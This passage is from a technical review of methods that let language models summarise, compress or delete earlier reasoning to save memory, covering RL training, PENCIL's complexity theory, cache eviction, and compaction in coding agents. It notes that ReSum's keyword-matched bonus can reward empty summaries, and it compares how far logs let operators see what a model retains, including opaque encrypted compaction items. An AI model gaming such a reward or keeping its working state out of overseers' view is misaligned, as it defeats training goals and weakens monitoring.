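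The comparison also favours Memento because neither the original model nor the control received this additional RL. Full-context RL added between 3.3 and 5.6 points in the InftyThink+ and Accordion-Thinking experiments. Qwen3-8B might gain less because it was already a finished reasoning model, but a gain of just over one point would put the control's average above Memento's. Kontonis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matched full-context run. Giving the control the same RL would show how much accuracy Memento still loses.

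### Rewarding summaries without deleting anything

*ReSum*, from June 2026, uses RL to encourage summaries but leaves all the earlier text in context. (A 2025 method for search agents has the same name.) In a pilot study, incorrect attempts were cut off at various points, and the model continued each one 100 times. Adding a phrase such as "In summary" at the cut improved accuracy by up to 30%.

For each training problem, the model makes a few complete attempts, and the software creates branches from them in two ways:

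- Where the model summarised on its own, the software removes the summarising phrase and has the model continue without it.
- At other points, it inserts such a phrase and has the model continue from there.

Training compares each branch with attempts that summarise and with attempts that don't, so it can reward a summary for improving the outcome. This assigns credit more precisely than giving the whole attempt one advantage. Attempts also earn a bonus of up to 0.2 for containing summarising phrases, whether or not the answer is correct. The software finds these phrases by matching keywords, so an empty summary can earn the same bonus as a useful one.

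Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 41.6% on six mathematics tests with this method and 37.6% with ordinary GRPO. Three other small language models gain 2.4 to 3.7 points. For the 7B model, the branches that remove the model's own summarising phrases contribute most. Its average falls to 38.9% without these branches and to 40.7% without the inserted phrases.

The 7B model's attempts are also about 18.6% shorter than with DGPO, an RL method that gives more weight to difficult problems. Any memory saving comes only from the shorter text. All attempts are limited to 4,096 tokens, less than one long block in Memento, so the results are weak evidence about very long reasoning.

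*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* also found that writing conclusions could improve accuracy when the original reasoning stayed visible. The two results suggest that summarising may itself improve accuracy, which can hide part of the loss from removing the original reasoning blocks.

### What "no loss" means

Yang and colleagues found that models of 4 and 7 billion parameters are about as accurate after summarised RL as after full-context RL from the same starting point. This is the best-matched comparison among the three systems that delete blocks. They describe the result as lossless compression, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the summaries keep everything that matters, because the model may not need a missing detail or may work it out again.

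The models in this comparison also performed far below what they could have reached. Qwen3-4B-Base scores 27.5% on AIME 2024 after full-context RL in this comparison, but 50.3% after the full-context RL of Yan and colleagues. The difference is large, though the scores aren't directly comparable because the training data and test settings differed. A weak model mostly solves easier problems, where a detail lost in summarising may matter less.

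The number of summaries also matters, because tests with few summaries can easily miss a loss of essential information. Accordion-Thinking allows at most six steps, and InftyThink+ settled at about three rounds during training, or about two summaries. In the earlier example, where each summary had a 2% chance of losing something essential, nine summaries caused about 17% of attempts to fail. Two would cause only about 4% to fail.

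Memento started from the strongest of these models, typically writes more summaries, and is the one that still loses accuracy after RL. This fits the idea that the loss grows with the number of summaries, but other explanations are possible because the full-context run is missing and the training methods differ. None of these papers applied RL to a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all their tests have short answers or programs that software can check. They did not test whether larger models can summarise without losing accuracy on longer and less clearly defined tasks.

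## What a model with a short memory can compute

A model that deletes its finished blocks can reason for much longer than its context window would otherwise allow, as long as it keeps what it needs. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) worked out which problems such a model could solve in principle and trained small models to test the idea.

### Replacing working with its result

PENCIL adds three markers to the model's vocabulary. The model writes a call marker when it starts a piece of working, a separator when it is ready to give the result, and a return marker after the result. When the return marker appears, the software applies this rule:

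**context, call, working, separator, answer, return → context, answer**

PENCIL deletes the working and the markers and adds the answer to the earlier context. The idea comes from programming, where a function uses temporary memory and returns only a result. Like function calls, calls in PENCIL can contain further calls, and each return marker closes the most recent open one.

Suppose the model has to decide whether any choice of true or false for x and y meets three conditions: "x or y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". It opens a call for the whole problem and tries each value of x in a nested call.

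| Step | What the model writes | What remains after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try x = true. This requires both y and not y, which is impossible. Answer: false. | Question, open call, "x = true: false" |
| 2 | Try x = false. This requires only y, so let y = true. Answer: true. | Question, open call, "x = true: false, x = false: true" |
| 3 | The second branch worked. Answer: true. | Question, "true" |

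The working for x = true is removed from the context before the model starts on x = false. Each additional variable can double the number of branches. The context grows much more slowly, because it holds only the current branch, with at most one open call per variable, and the short answers from finished branches.

An answer can also begin with its own call marker, in which case it replaces the old working with a new starting point. Yang, Srebro and colleagues call this tail recursion, after a similar programming technique, and it closely resembles InftyThink's loop. PENCIL also rebuilds part of its cache from text. The model recomputes the answer's keys and values, because the text before it has changed, but can reuse those of the earlier context.

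### Time and space

The theory behind PENCIL uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. At each step the head reads the current cell, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes there, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. Any algorithm can run on such a machine. Its time, T, is the number of steps it takes, and its space, S, is the number of cells it uses.

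A computation can take many more steps than the number of memory cells it uses. A machine that counts up in binary until 30 cells all hold ones takes more than a billion steps, but it needs only about 30 cells because it keeps overwriting them.

A model that reasons with full context cannot overwrite anything, but it can still simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought is long enough. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the tokens record the history of the computation and the model works out the current state of the tape from them. The context therefore grows with T, and the binary counter would need a context of more than a billion tokens.

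The main theorem in *PENCIL* removes this requirement. For every Turing machine, some fixed-size transformer (the type of neural network behind these language models) gives the same output on every input when it uses the deletion rule. The transformer writes O(T) tokens, meaning at most a constant multiple of T, and never has more than O(S) tokens in context. For the binary counter, the model would still write billions of tokens, but its context would stay within a constant multiple of 30.

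Accordion-Thinking and Memento cannot do this, because they keep all their summaries. To stay within O(S), a model also has to replace its old summaries, as InftyThink does.

### How the proof works

The transformer in the proof alternates between simulating the machine and writing down its state.

Each token in the simulation records the new internal state, the symbol written and the head's movement for one step. To choose the next token, the model adds up the movements to find where the head is. It then uses attention to find the last token that wrote to that cell, and reads the symbol from it. The machine's rules determine the next step from that symbol and the current state.

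As the simulation continues, more and more of these tokens describe symbols that later steps have overwritten. The model therefore pauses the simulation and writes out the current contents of the tape, the position of the head and the internal state. This summary is roughly S tokens long and contains everything needed to continue the simulation. The software then deletes all the earlier text.

The model has to choose when to summarise. In the proof, it writes the state as soon as the state would be at most half as long as the text it replaces. Suppose a computation takes a million steps and its state always fills 100 tokens. After each deletion, the context contains 100 tokens. The model simulates another 100 steps, which adds 100 tokens, and then writes the new state in 100 more, so the context peaks at 300. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, not counting the markers.

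| When the model writes the state | Total tokens | Peak context |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 101 million | 201 |
| When this halves the text | 2 million | 300 |
| Never | 1 million | 1 million |

Writing the state after every step keeps the context short but multiplies the total number of tokens by about S. Under the halving rule, the states together use no more tokens than the simulated steps, apart from a small allowance for the input, so the total is at most about 2T.

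A sliding window, in which the model sees only its most recent tokens, also limits the context to O(S), according to the review in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026). *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a window of this size is enough to simulate the machine. But that construction needs at least on the order of S tokens for each step of the machine, according to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), so its total token count is closer to the first row of the table.

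Unlike real transformers, the one in PENCIL's proof attends only to the tokens with the highest score, and its numbers have to become more precise as S grows. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove the same limits on tokens and context for ordinary softmax attention with rounded numbers. However, the depth and width of their transformer grow with the logarithm of S. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

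### Which problems this brings within reach

Computer scientists group problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

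Yang, Srebro and colleagues show that if the context can grow only polynomially with the input, a model using PENCIL can solve every problem in PSPACE, while one that keeps its full chain of thought can solve only those in P. Without deletion, the model can write only a polynomial number of tokens, and each takes a polynomial amount of computation, so the whole process takes polynomial time. A model using PENCIL deletes tokens as it works, so it can write far more than its context can hold.

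Hard problems still take a long time because the total number of tokens depends on T, which can grow exponentially. In the paper's experiments, the longest full solution to a logic problem with 10 variables had 151,661 tokens. If that length doubled with each extra variable, a problem with 30 variables would need about 159 billion tokens. A model using PENCIL could keep its context short, but it would still have to write all those tokens.

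Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem outside P, either. Most computer scientists expect that it does, but if the two classes are equal, the corollary does not show that PENCIL can solve any additional problems. A proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, because NP lies between them. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that whether P differs from NP is still an open question.

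*PENCIL* relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis when it remarks that satisfiability, the problem of whether a logic formula can be made true, requires an exponentially long chain of thought. The theorem and its corollary do not depend on the hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, writes that OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis, which removes the basis for the remark. He gives the running time of the model's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which is less than exponential but more than polynomial, so it does not put satisfiability in P. The algorithm uses only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, and OpenAI published its proof in Lean,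 a language that lets a computer check every step.

### Experiments on logic problems and Einstein's puzzle

Yang, Srebro and colleagues tested PENCIL on three tasks:

- **Satisfiability:** formulas with 3 to 10 variables and 4.3 conditions per variable, a ratio close to where such problems are hardest.
- **Quantified formulas:** similar formulas that must hold for every value of some variables and at least one value of others.
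- **Einstein's puzzle:** clues in words about five houses, such as which one is next to the bird owner's, from which the model has to work out who owns the fish.

The researchers wrote programs that solved the problems step by step, and trained small transformers to imitate the solutions. The models for the formulas had about 10.6 million parameters, and the model for the puzzle had about 25 million. All had a context window of 2,048 tokens. The ordinary chain-of-thought models were trained on the same solutions, including the markers, but with nothing deleted. Each test used 100 new problems.

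| Task | Longest text, full → with deletion | Accuracy, full chain of thought | Accuracy, PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 10 variables | 13,804 → 2,507 | 50% | 100% |
| Quantified formulas, 10 variables | 151,661 → 649 | 73% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 → 3,335 | 25% | 97% |

(The paper's text gives 61% instead of 73% for the ordinary model on quantified formulas.)

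On satisfiability, the ordinary model does no better than guessing, which would score 50% because half of the formulas have a solution. On the puzzle, guessing one of the five owners would score 20%. Both methods score 99% on smaller problems, with six variables for satisfiability and three houses for the puzzle. With four houses, the ordinary model falls to 34% while PENCIL scores 100%.

The ordinary models fail largely because the researchers cut off any text longer than 2,048 tokens, so the longest solutions to the puzzle lost almost 99% of their length. The results therefore show the advantage of fitting within that limit, not that deletion makes a model reason better when it has enough room. In a separate test without the limit, on quantified formulas with three to six variables, PENCIL reached its best performance with less computation in attention.

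Even with deletion, the longest texts for satisfiability and the puzzle exceeded the window. This may be one reason PENCIL's steps did not always match the correct solution. The match was 83% for satisfiability with 10 variables and 78% for the five-house puzzle, but 100% for quantified formulas, where every text fitted in the window.

The paper also notes that GPT-4, a far larger model from 2023, fails at the five-house puzzle. That comparison provides little evidence about the effect of deletion, because the 25-million-parameter model had trained on 10,000 worked solutions to similar puzzles, while GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt.

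### Knowing what to keep

The theorem shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would find it. Yang, Srebro and colleagues construct theirs by hand, using a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers. Brösamle and Eckstein stress that their own results have the same limitation, and note that transformers are hard to train even on some simpler tasks they can perform in theory.

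Training can work very well when the examples show exactly what to keep. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a small transformer to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. After every 512 tokens of working, the model wrote out the program's exact state and continued from that alone. Its training puzzles each took the program at most 4,096 tokens. The model solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each.

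A million tokens is about 2,000 blocks, far more than in any test of InftyThink, Accordion-Thinking or Memento. Even if every one of the hardest puzzles had needed only 2,000 blocks, a 92% success rate would mean only about one block in 24,000 went wrong. If 2% of the summaries had left out something essential, the model would almost never have solved one of these puzzles. Brösamle and Eckstein's explanation is that hard Sudokus need no more space than easy ones, so each block looks like those the model saw in training, however long the solution gets.

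A model working on an open mathematical problem has no such program to imitate. *PENCIL* defines a state as a shortened text from which the computation continues exactly as it would have from the full text. For a Sudoku, the grid and the list of untried options are enough. For a mathematical argument in ordinary language, nobody can specify in advance which facts the state must contain. Keeping the full text is always sufficient but saves no memory. The model has to guess what it will need, and a failed approach that seems safe to forget may contain a formula that becomes useful much later.

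The amount of space such a problem needs is also unknown. Yang, Srebro and colleagues argue that most useful computations need much less space than time. This is true of searches like those in their experiments, but a proof that depends on many intermediate results may have to keep most of them until the end. The theorem then allows only a modest reduction in context.

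## Saving memory without written summaries

A written summary is one way to carry reasoning forward after the original text leaves the cache. Other methods keep a few learned vectors, a selection of the original tokens, a limited number of complete steps, or just the most recent text. With these methods, the model spends no time writing summaries, and most of them don't need training texts that contain summaries.

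### Compressing text into vectors

*LightThinker* (2025) compresses each paragraph of reasoning into the cache entries of a few special tokens. When the model finishes a paragraph, the software inserts these tokens, nine for a Qwen model and seven for a Llama model. The model processes them without generating any text. They attend to the question, the earlier special tokens and the new paragraph, so their keys and values can hold information from all three. The software then deletes the paragraph's own cache entries.

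The model learns what to store in the vectors during SFT, without anyone specifying their contents. A mask hides each finished paragraph, as in Memento's second training stage. If the vectors lack something useful, the model predicts the later text less well, and training adjusts it to store more.

On four sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.8% accuracy with LightThinker and 62.9% with full context. LightThinker cut the model's peak cache by 70%, from 4,336 tokens to 1,289. It also cut the peak cache of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 70%, but that model's average accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

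The small loss for Qwen may be due in large part to a weak baseline. In *HybridThinker*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retrained LightThinker on the same kind of model and ran the same four tests. LightThinker averaged 62.9%, almost the same as before, but their full-context model reached 68.8%.

Their own method keeps nine special tokens per paragraph and also leaves each paragraph in the cache while the model writes the next three. This gives the model exact numbers and conditions for a little longer. It also creates a problem in training, because a model that can see the recent text learns to read it directly and neglects the vectors. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore hide some paragraphs immediately during training and leave others visible for a while. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

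| Test | Full context | LightThinker | HybridThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.9% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 37.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 81.0% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Average accuracy | 68.8% | 62.9% | 68.8% |
| Average peak tokens | 3,299 | 1,115 | 1,264 |

HybridThinker matches full context on average only because of its large lead on GPQA. It scores lower on the other three tests, including almost eight points lower on BBH. It is hard to see why compression would help so much with science questions, so the GPQA result needs replication.

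*ABRIDGEKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors on much longer reasoning. The method compresses the text after every 512 tokens, regardless of where the model is in its argument. It runs 256 learned "pause tokens" through the model in one pass, and they attend to the whole 512-token block. Each layer then keeps the entries of 64, 128 or 256 pause tokens. The average is 128, so the stored reasoning takes up a quarter of its original space.

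To divide this space among the layers, Cai and colleagues halved one layer's allowance at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They gave 256 entries to each of the six most sensitive layers and 64 to each of the twelve least sensitive. They also spread the pause tokens' positions through the block those tokens replace, whereas earlier methods placed them after the block. Attention depends on the distance between tokens, and this change alone added 6.2 points.

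Qwen3-4B-Base with AbridgeKV succeeded in 43.0% of its attempts at 446 competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The same model trained on the same data with a full cache succeeded in 43.8%, a difference within the margin of error. On a busy H100 GPU, the model finished a problem 3.2 times as fast with AbridgeKV as with a full cache. LightThinker, which Cai and colleagues also trained on this data, scored 33.3%, although it kept fewer cache entries than AbridgeKV, 97 for every 512 tokens.

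AbridgeKV compresses less than Memento, but the model processes all the pause tokens at once instead of writing a summary one token at a time. AbridgeKV also doesn't need another model to divide and summarise its training texts. The main comparison leaves out Memento, so it does not show which method is more accurate with the same amount of memory.

Vectors make errors difficult to trace. In one arithmetic problem from *LightThinker*, the model found the right answer while reasoning but then used 4,000 in its written solution where another number belonged. The researchers inferred that the vectors had kept 4,000 and 24,000 but lost 8,000, and they report that such errors are frequent on GSM8K. In a written summary, the omission would have been visible before the model made the mistake. The follow-up, *LightThinker++* (2026), adds explicit commit, expand and fold operations that control the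 visibility of each step.

### Keeping only some of the tokens

Another way to save memory is to delete the cache entries that seem least important and keep the rest unchanged. *H2O* (2023), short for "heavy-hitter oracle", is an early and influential method of this kind. It needs no training and keeps the entries for the most recent tokens and the "heavy hitters", the older tokens that have received the most attention so far.

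The weakness is that past attention doesn't always predict what the model will need. A formula from early in the reasoning may receive little attention until a later step uses it. If the software has deleted the formula by then, no summary or vector remains in its place.

Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues tested several deletion methods on reasoning tasks in *Hold Onto That Thought*. They allowed the cache to hold between 128 and 512 tokens. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B:

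| Method | GSM8K, 128 tokens | GSM8K, 512 tokens | MATH-500, 128 tokens | MATH-500, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 33% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| SnapKV-D | 80% | 78% | 43% | 45% |
| Full cache | 81% | 81% | 47% | 47% |

SnapKV-D is the researchers' adaptation of a method for compressing long prompts. It scores older tokens by the attention they receive from a window of recent ones, so a token that mattered only at the beginning is dropped. It performs nearly as well as the full cache even when it keeps only 128 tokens.

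However, the test stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens. This limit probably cut off many answers, so the results are weak evidence about long reasoning. Even with a full cache, the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 47% on MATH-500 in this test, compared with 87% in *Think Clearly*, discussed below.

Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues also found that a small cache can make answers longer. In one example, a model with a 256-token cache kept repeating itself and never gave an answer. The effect is much larger when the model is allowed to write more. Cai and colleagues tested H2O on 60 competition problems with a quarter of the cache and a limit of 32,000 tokens. They found that 58% of attempts reached the limit, and accuracy was 10.0%, against 29.8% with a full cache. R-KV, a newer method that also removes entries that resemble one another, scored 42.6% on all 446 problems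 with a similar amount of memory. That is close to the full cache's 43.8%, but 32% of R-KV's attempts reached the limit, compared with 3.4% for the full cache. The cache therefore has to be held for longer, which offsets much of the memory saved per token.

In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) delete tokens mainly to improve accuracy. Every 200 tokens, their software adds an instruction to stop thinking and write a one-sentence summary, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. The model never writes the summary. The software measures the attention from the marker to each earlier token, deletes tokens from the steps that receive the least attention, removes the instruction and lets the model continue.

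With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 75.0% to 82.5%, a gain of three problems out of 40, and the average cache shrank by 10.3%. Across six mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 63.4%, but the cache shrank by only 3%. The accuracy improvement may be real, since removing failed attempts could reduce distraction, but the method saves little memory in this form.

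### Learning what to delete

In Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Garbage Collection*, the model learns through RL which parts of the cache to discard:

1. The model writes a fixed number of tokens, 256 in the first experiment.
2. The software divides the cache into blocks of 32 tokens and scores each block by the attention it receives from the five newest tokens.
3. It samples which half of the blocks to keep, favouring those with high scores, and deletes the rest. Each layer makes its own selection, and even parts of the question can go.
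4. When the answer is complete, a correct result makes both the words and the deletions in that attempt more likely.

Because the sampling is random, attempts at the same problem lose different blocks, so training can favour the deletions that led to correct answers. The cache also has a fixed size limit. Once it settles, it holds 512 tokens before each deletion and 256 afterwards, however long the model reasons.

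Li and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With a peak cache 2.4 times smaller than normal, the model solved 49.6% of the test problems. The best fixed deletion rule reached 21.2%, but it was applied to a model trained without deletions. When they trained a model with deletions but did not reward its choice of what to delete, it reached 35.7%. Training with deletions therefore seems to account for about half of the lead, and learning what to delete for the rest.

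On AMC and AIME problems, the method stayed fairly close to full-cache RL with a peak cache two to three times smaller. That comparison uses pass@32, so it can hide a loss of consistency. Answers could have at most 3,850 tokens, so it is unclear whether the method would work for reasoning ten times as long.

### Overwriting labelled steps

*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) gives the model a fixed set of labels called thought registers. The model begins every step with a label, and when it uses a label again, the software deletes the step that previously had it. With 16 labels, at most 16 steps remain active.

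Jin illustrates this with three registers and the problem of finding the derivative of f⁻¹ at 9, where f(x) = x + ∛(x + 1).

| Step | Register | What the model writes | Steps kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | The derivative is 1/f′(f⁻¹(9)) | a |
| b | 1 | f(7) = 9, so f⁻¹(9) = 7 | a, b |
| c | 2 | The derivative is therefore 1/f′(7) | a, b, c |
| d | 0 | f′(7) = 13/12 | b, c, d |
| e | 1 | The answer is 12/13 | c, d, e |

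Step c combines the results of the first two steps, so the model can safely overwrite them. The method has no separate summaries, so it depends on the model restating earlier results in later steps.

To make training examples, Jin had a Gemini model divide 5,000 solutions into steps and mark which steps depended on which. An algorithm then assigned the labels. Jin then briefly trained the reasoning model with RL, giving a smaller reward for a correct answer the more tokens the model kept in its cache.

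The resulting Qwen3-4B model scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 1,586 cached tokens, while the full-cache version scored 14.4% with 3,858. On AIME 2025, the scores were 19.2% and 17.1%, with a similar reduction in cache size. But the full-cache version had no RL, which could explain the whole accuracy gap. In a separate test that seems to have used SFT alone, the register model scored 17.1% on AIME 2025, the same as the full-cache version. These results suggest that the method can cut the cache by more than half without an obvious loss of accuracy, though accuracy was low in both versions.

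### Carrying over the latest text

Delethink, by Aghajohari and colleagues, is the simplest method. The model reasons until its context reaches 8,000 tokens. The software then keeps only the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (in case they contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and computes a new cache from this text. The model continues for another 4,000 tokens before the next reset.

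If an early result still matters, the model has to repeat it before it drops out of the carried-over text. In the number-base problem from the beginning, the condition that b + 7 divides 56 would disappear after two resets unless the model repeated it. RL encourages such repetition, just as it encourages complete summaries.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in this way with a limit of 24,000 tokens per answer. The model matched or beat one trained with full-context RL and the same token limit on three mathematics competitions, and did about as well on science and programming, with a context at most a third as long. They then raised the limit to 96,000 tokens and trained for another 150 steps, after which the model scored 49% on AIME 2024 with answers averaging 36,000 tokens. They estimate that RL with answers of about 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one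 H100 GPU, compared with 27 months for full-context RL.

Much larger models can reason in this way without special training. With resets at 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched or exceeded its full-context accuracy, and GPT-OSS-120B nearly matched its own. By majority vote, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 GPQA-Diamond questions with resets and 159 without. Reasoning models seem to repeat important results often enough that the recent text usually contains what they need.

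This does not hold for every task. The researchers chose crosswords as a difficult case because the model has to remember words it found much earlier. The untrained models still solved some of them, but deletion clearly hurt their performance. A written summary could list the words already found in far fewer than 4,000 tokens.

### A direct comparison

Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods with Accordion-Thinking, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

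| Method | RL with its own format? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Yes | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| H2O | No | 44.9% | 44.7% |
| LightThinker | No | 47.8% | 47.6% |
| Delethink | Yes | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| Accordion-Thinking | Yes | 52.7% | 52.1% |

The second column is partly inferred. Yang and colleagues state that they applied each rival's original method to the fine-tuned models. H2O involves no training and LightThinker uses only SFT, so Delethink was presumably the only rival to receive RL for its own format.

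This makes the table a poor test of vectors against written summaries. Compared with the same models using full context before RL, LightThinker lost only 0.7 points with the 7B model and nothing with the 4B model, while Accordion-Thinking lost 2.8 and 4.9 points at that stage. With RL, LightThinker might have done as well as the others.

Delethink provides the fairer comparison. RL raised its accuracy with the 7B model from 45.3% to 52.3%. Accordion-Thinking also gained 7.0 points, and the two finished 0.4 points apart, too small a difference to tell which is more accurate. Written summaries therefore seem to add little accuracy here beyond what a model can gain by learning to work from its latest text.

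The tests may have been too short to reveal a difference. After full-context RL, the 7B model's context peaked at an average of 4,900 tokens on MATH-500 and 10,300 on AIME 2024. If Yang and colleagues kept Delethink's usual 8,000-token limit, many answers needed one reset or none. Summaries should help more when a model has to remember an early result across many resets, as in the crosswords. Summaries can also save more memory, since Delethink always carries over 4,000 tokens, useful or not.

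### What a reader can still see

With any of these methods, the operator can keep a record of the reasoning, because the software can save the words as the model writes them, even though it deletes cache entries. The methods differ in what the operator can learn from those records about the information the model is still using.

| Method | What the model keeps | What makes the choice | What a log can show |
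|---|---|---|---|
| Written summaries | Summary text | The model, in writing | The summaries |
| LightThinker, AbridgeKV | Learned vectors | The trained model | When compression happened, but not what it kept |
| HybridThinker | Learned vectors and the last three paragraphs | The trained model and a fixed rule | The recent paragraphs, but not the vectors' content |
| H2O, Think Clearly | Selected tokens | A formula based on attention | Which tokens remain |
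| Neural Garbage Collection | Selected blocks of tokens | The model, through RL | Which blocks remain in each layer |
| Thought registers | Up to 16 steps | The model, by reusing labels | Which steps remain |
| Delethink | The latest 4,000 tokens | A fixed rule | The exact text carried over |

After selective deletion, a list of the remaining tokens can be hard to interpret. In the number-base problem, "56" might remain in some layers while the words explaining its role are gone. Thought registers are easier to follow because they keep whole steps, but the labels don't show exactly which tokens are still visible. Jin's software frees memory in pages of 64 tokens, so the end of a deleted step stays visible if it shares a page with an active one.

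Delethink gives the most exact record because it rebuilds its cache from text, but a reader still has to work out what matters in the 4,000 carried-over tokens. A written summary shows this directly, which could make monitoring easier. In Memento, however, the summary's cache entries also retain traces of the deleted block.

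## Summaries in long-running agents

An agent's context contains much more than its own reasoning. As a coding agent works, its context fills up with the user's instructions, file contents, command and test output, and a record of its edits. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a realistic project this material can use up a 200,000-token window. Most agents deal with this through compaction, in which a language model summarises the history, the software removes the original from the context, and the agent continues from the summary.

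This is the same loop as in summarised reasoning, but the timing and scale differ. Memento summarises about 1,150 tokens at a time, as soon as the model finishes a block. Compaction usually happens when the context approaches a token limit, so a single summary may replace 100,000 tokens and dozens of steps. It also reduces peak memory less, because the context grows to nearly its full size before every summary. With a cache like Qwen3-8B's, 100,000 tokens would take 14.7 GB. The main purpose of compaction is to let the agent keep working after its context window would have filled up.

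Some of what the software removes still exists elsewhere. The agent can reopen a file it has edited, rerun a test, or repeat a web search, although searching again takes time and the results may have changed. But a remark the user made at the start may exist only in the conversation, and if the summary leaves it out, the agent may have no way to recover it.

### Compaction in products

OpenAI lets developers set a token threshold at which the server compacts the context, according to its developer guide, which used GPT-6.2 Astra in some examples in November 2026. A developer's program can also request compaction at any time. Either way, the server returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward. The program sends this item back with its next request but can't read it, and OpenAI calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". OpenAI has also deprecated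 custom instructions for compaction, so developers are losing one way to specify what the model should keep.

Anthropic's Claude also writes its summaries on the company's server. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request a summary at any time or have the server write one when the token count reaches a threshold. Both options were in beta in November 2026, and Anthropic recommended the first.

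In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* gave the default threshold for summarising as 150,000 tokens. The default prompt instructs Claude to write down anything that would help it continue, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The server returns a block containing the summary and drops the earlier messages. Developers can replace the prompt, keep recent messages word for word, or pause after the summary to add instructions back. Instead of using summaries, they can have the software clear old tool results by rule, as Anthropic's *Context editing* explains.

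These guides explain how to use compaction but not how the companies trained their models for it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has published more about training. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes how Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns to summarise through RL. When the context reaches a fixed number of tokens, the software prompts Composer for a summary. Composer reasons about what to include, writes the summary, and continues from a new context that contains the summary, the state of its plan and the remaining tasks. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, much as in InftyThink+.

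Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt, which was thousands of tokens long and produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Composer's summaries also halved the "error from compaction" on Cursor's own set of programming tasks, at thresholds of both 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush do not define this error, but it is presumably the drop in score that compaction causes.

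In one example, Composer worked for 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 tokens of readable text with headings. The summary covers the user's goal, the changes so far, the errors and their fixes, and the locations of the important files. It also records that the program still fails to produce an image and suggests where to look for the cause. Composer eventually solved the task.

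Users of other agents may see much less. According to a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, some agents provide a summary that users can view, while others provide only an encrypted result or a signal when compaction starts and ends.

### Letting the model choose the moment

A token threshold can interrupt an agent in the middle of a calculation or search. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, tried to avoid this without any training. Their method, SelfCompact, works as follows:

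1. At regular intervals, the software adds a short set of criteria to the context and asks the model whether to summarise now.
2. The criteria favour summarising when the model has finished part of the task or is converging on an answer. They advise against it when the model is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model has to support its judgement with exact quotations from its recent work.
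3. If the model decides to continue, the software removes the question and the reply, and the work goes on as before.
4. If it decides to summarise, the same model writes a summary, and the software resets the context to the original task and that summary.

The model can therefore stop only at points the software provides. Each check takes little compute because the model can reuse its existing cache.

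Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three agents on 150 questions from each of three web-search benchmarks. They used four other methods as comparisons, one of which never shortened the context. The other three shortened the context when it reached 30% of the window, by deleting the whole history, keeping only the last three turns, or writing a summary. The table gives average accuracy and cost per question.

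| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% ($0.13) | 54.6% ($0.19) | 48.9% ($0.25) |
| Delete everything | 38.2% ($0.03) | 57.5% ($0.04) | 52.1% ($0.09) |
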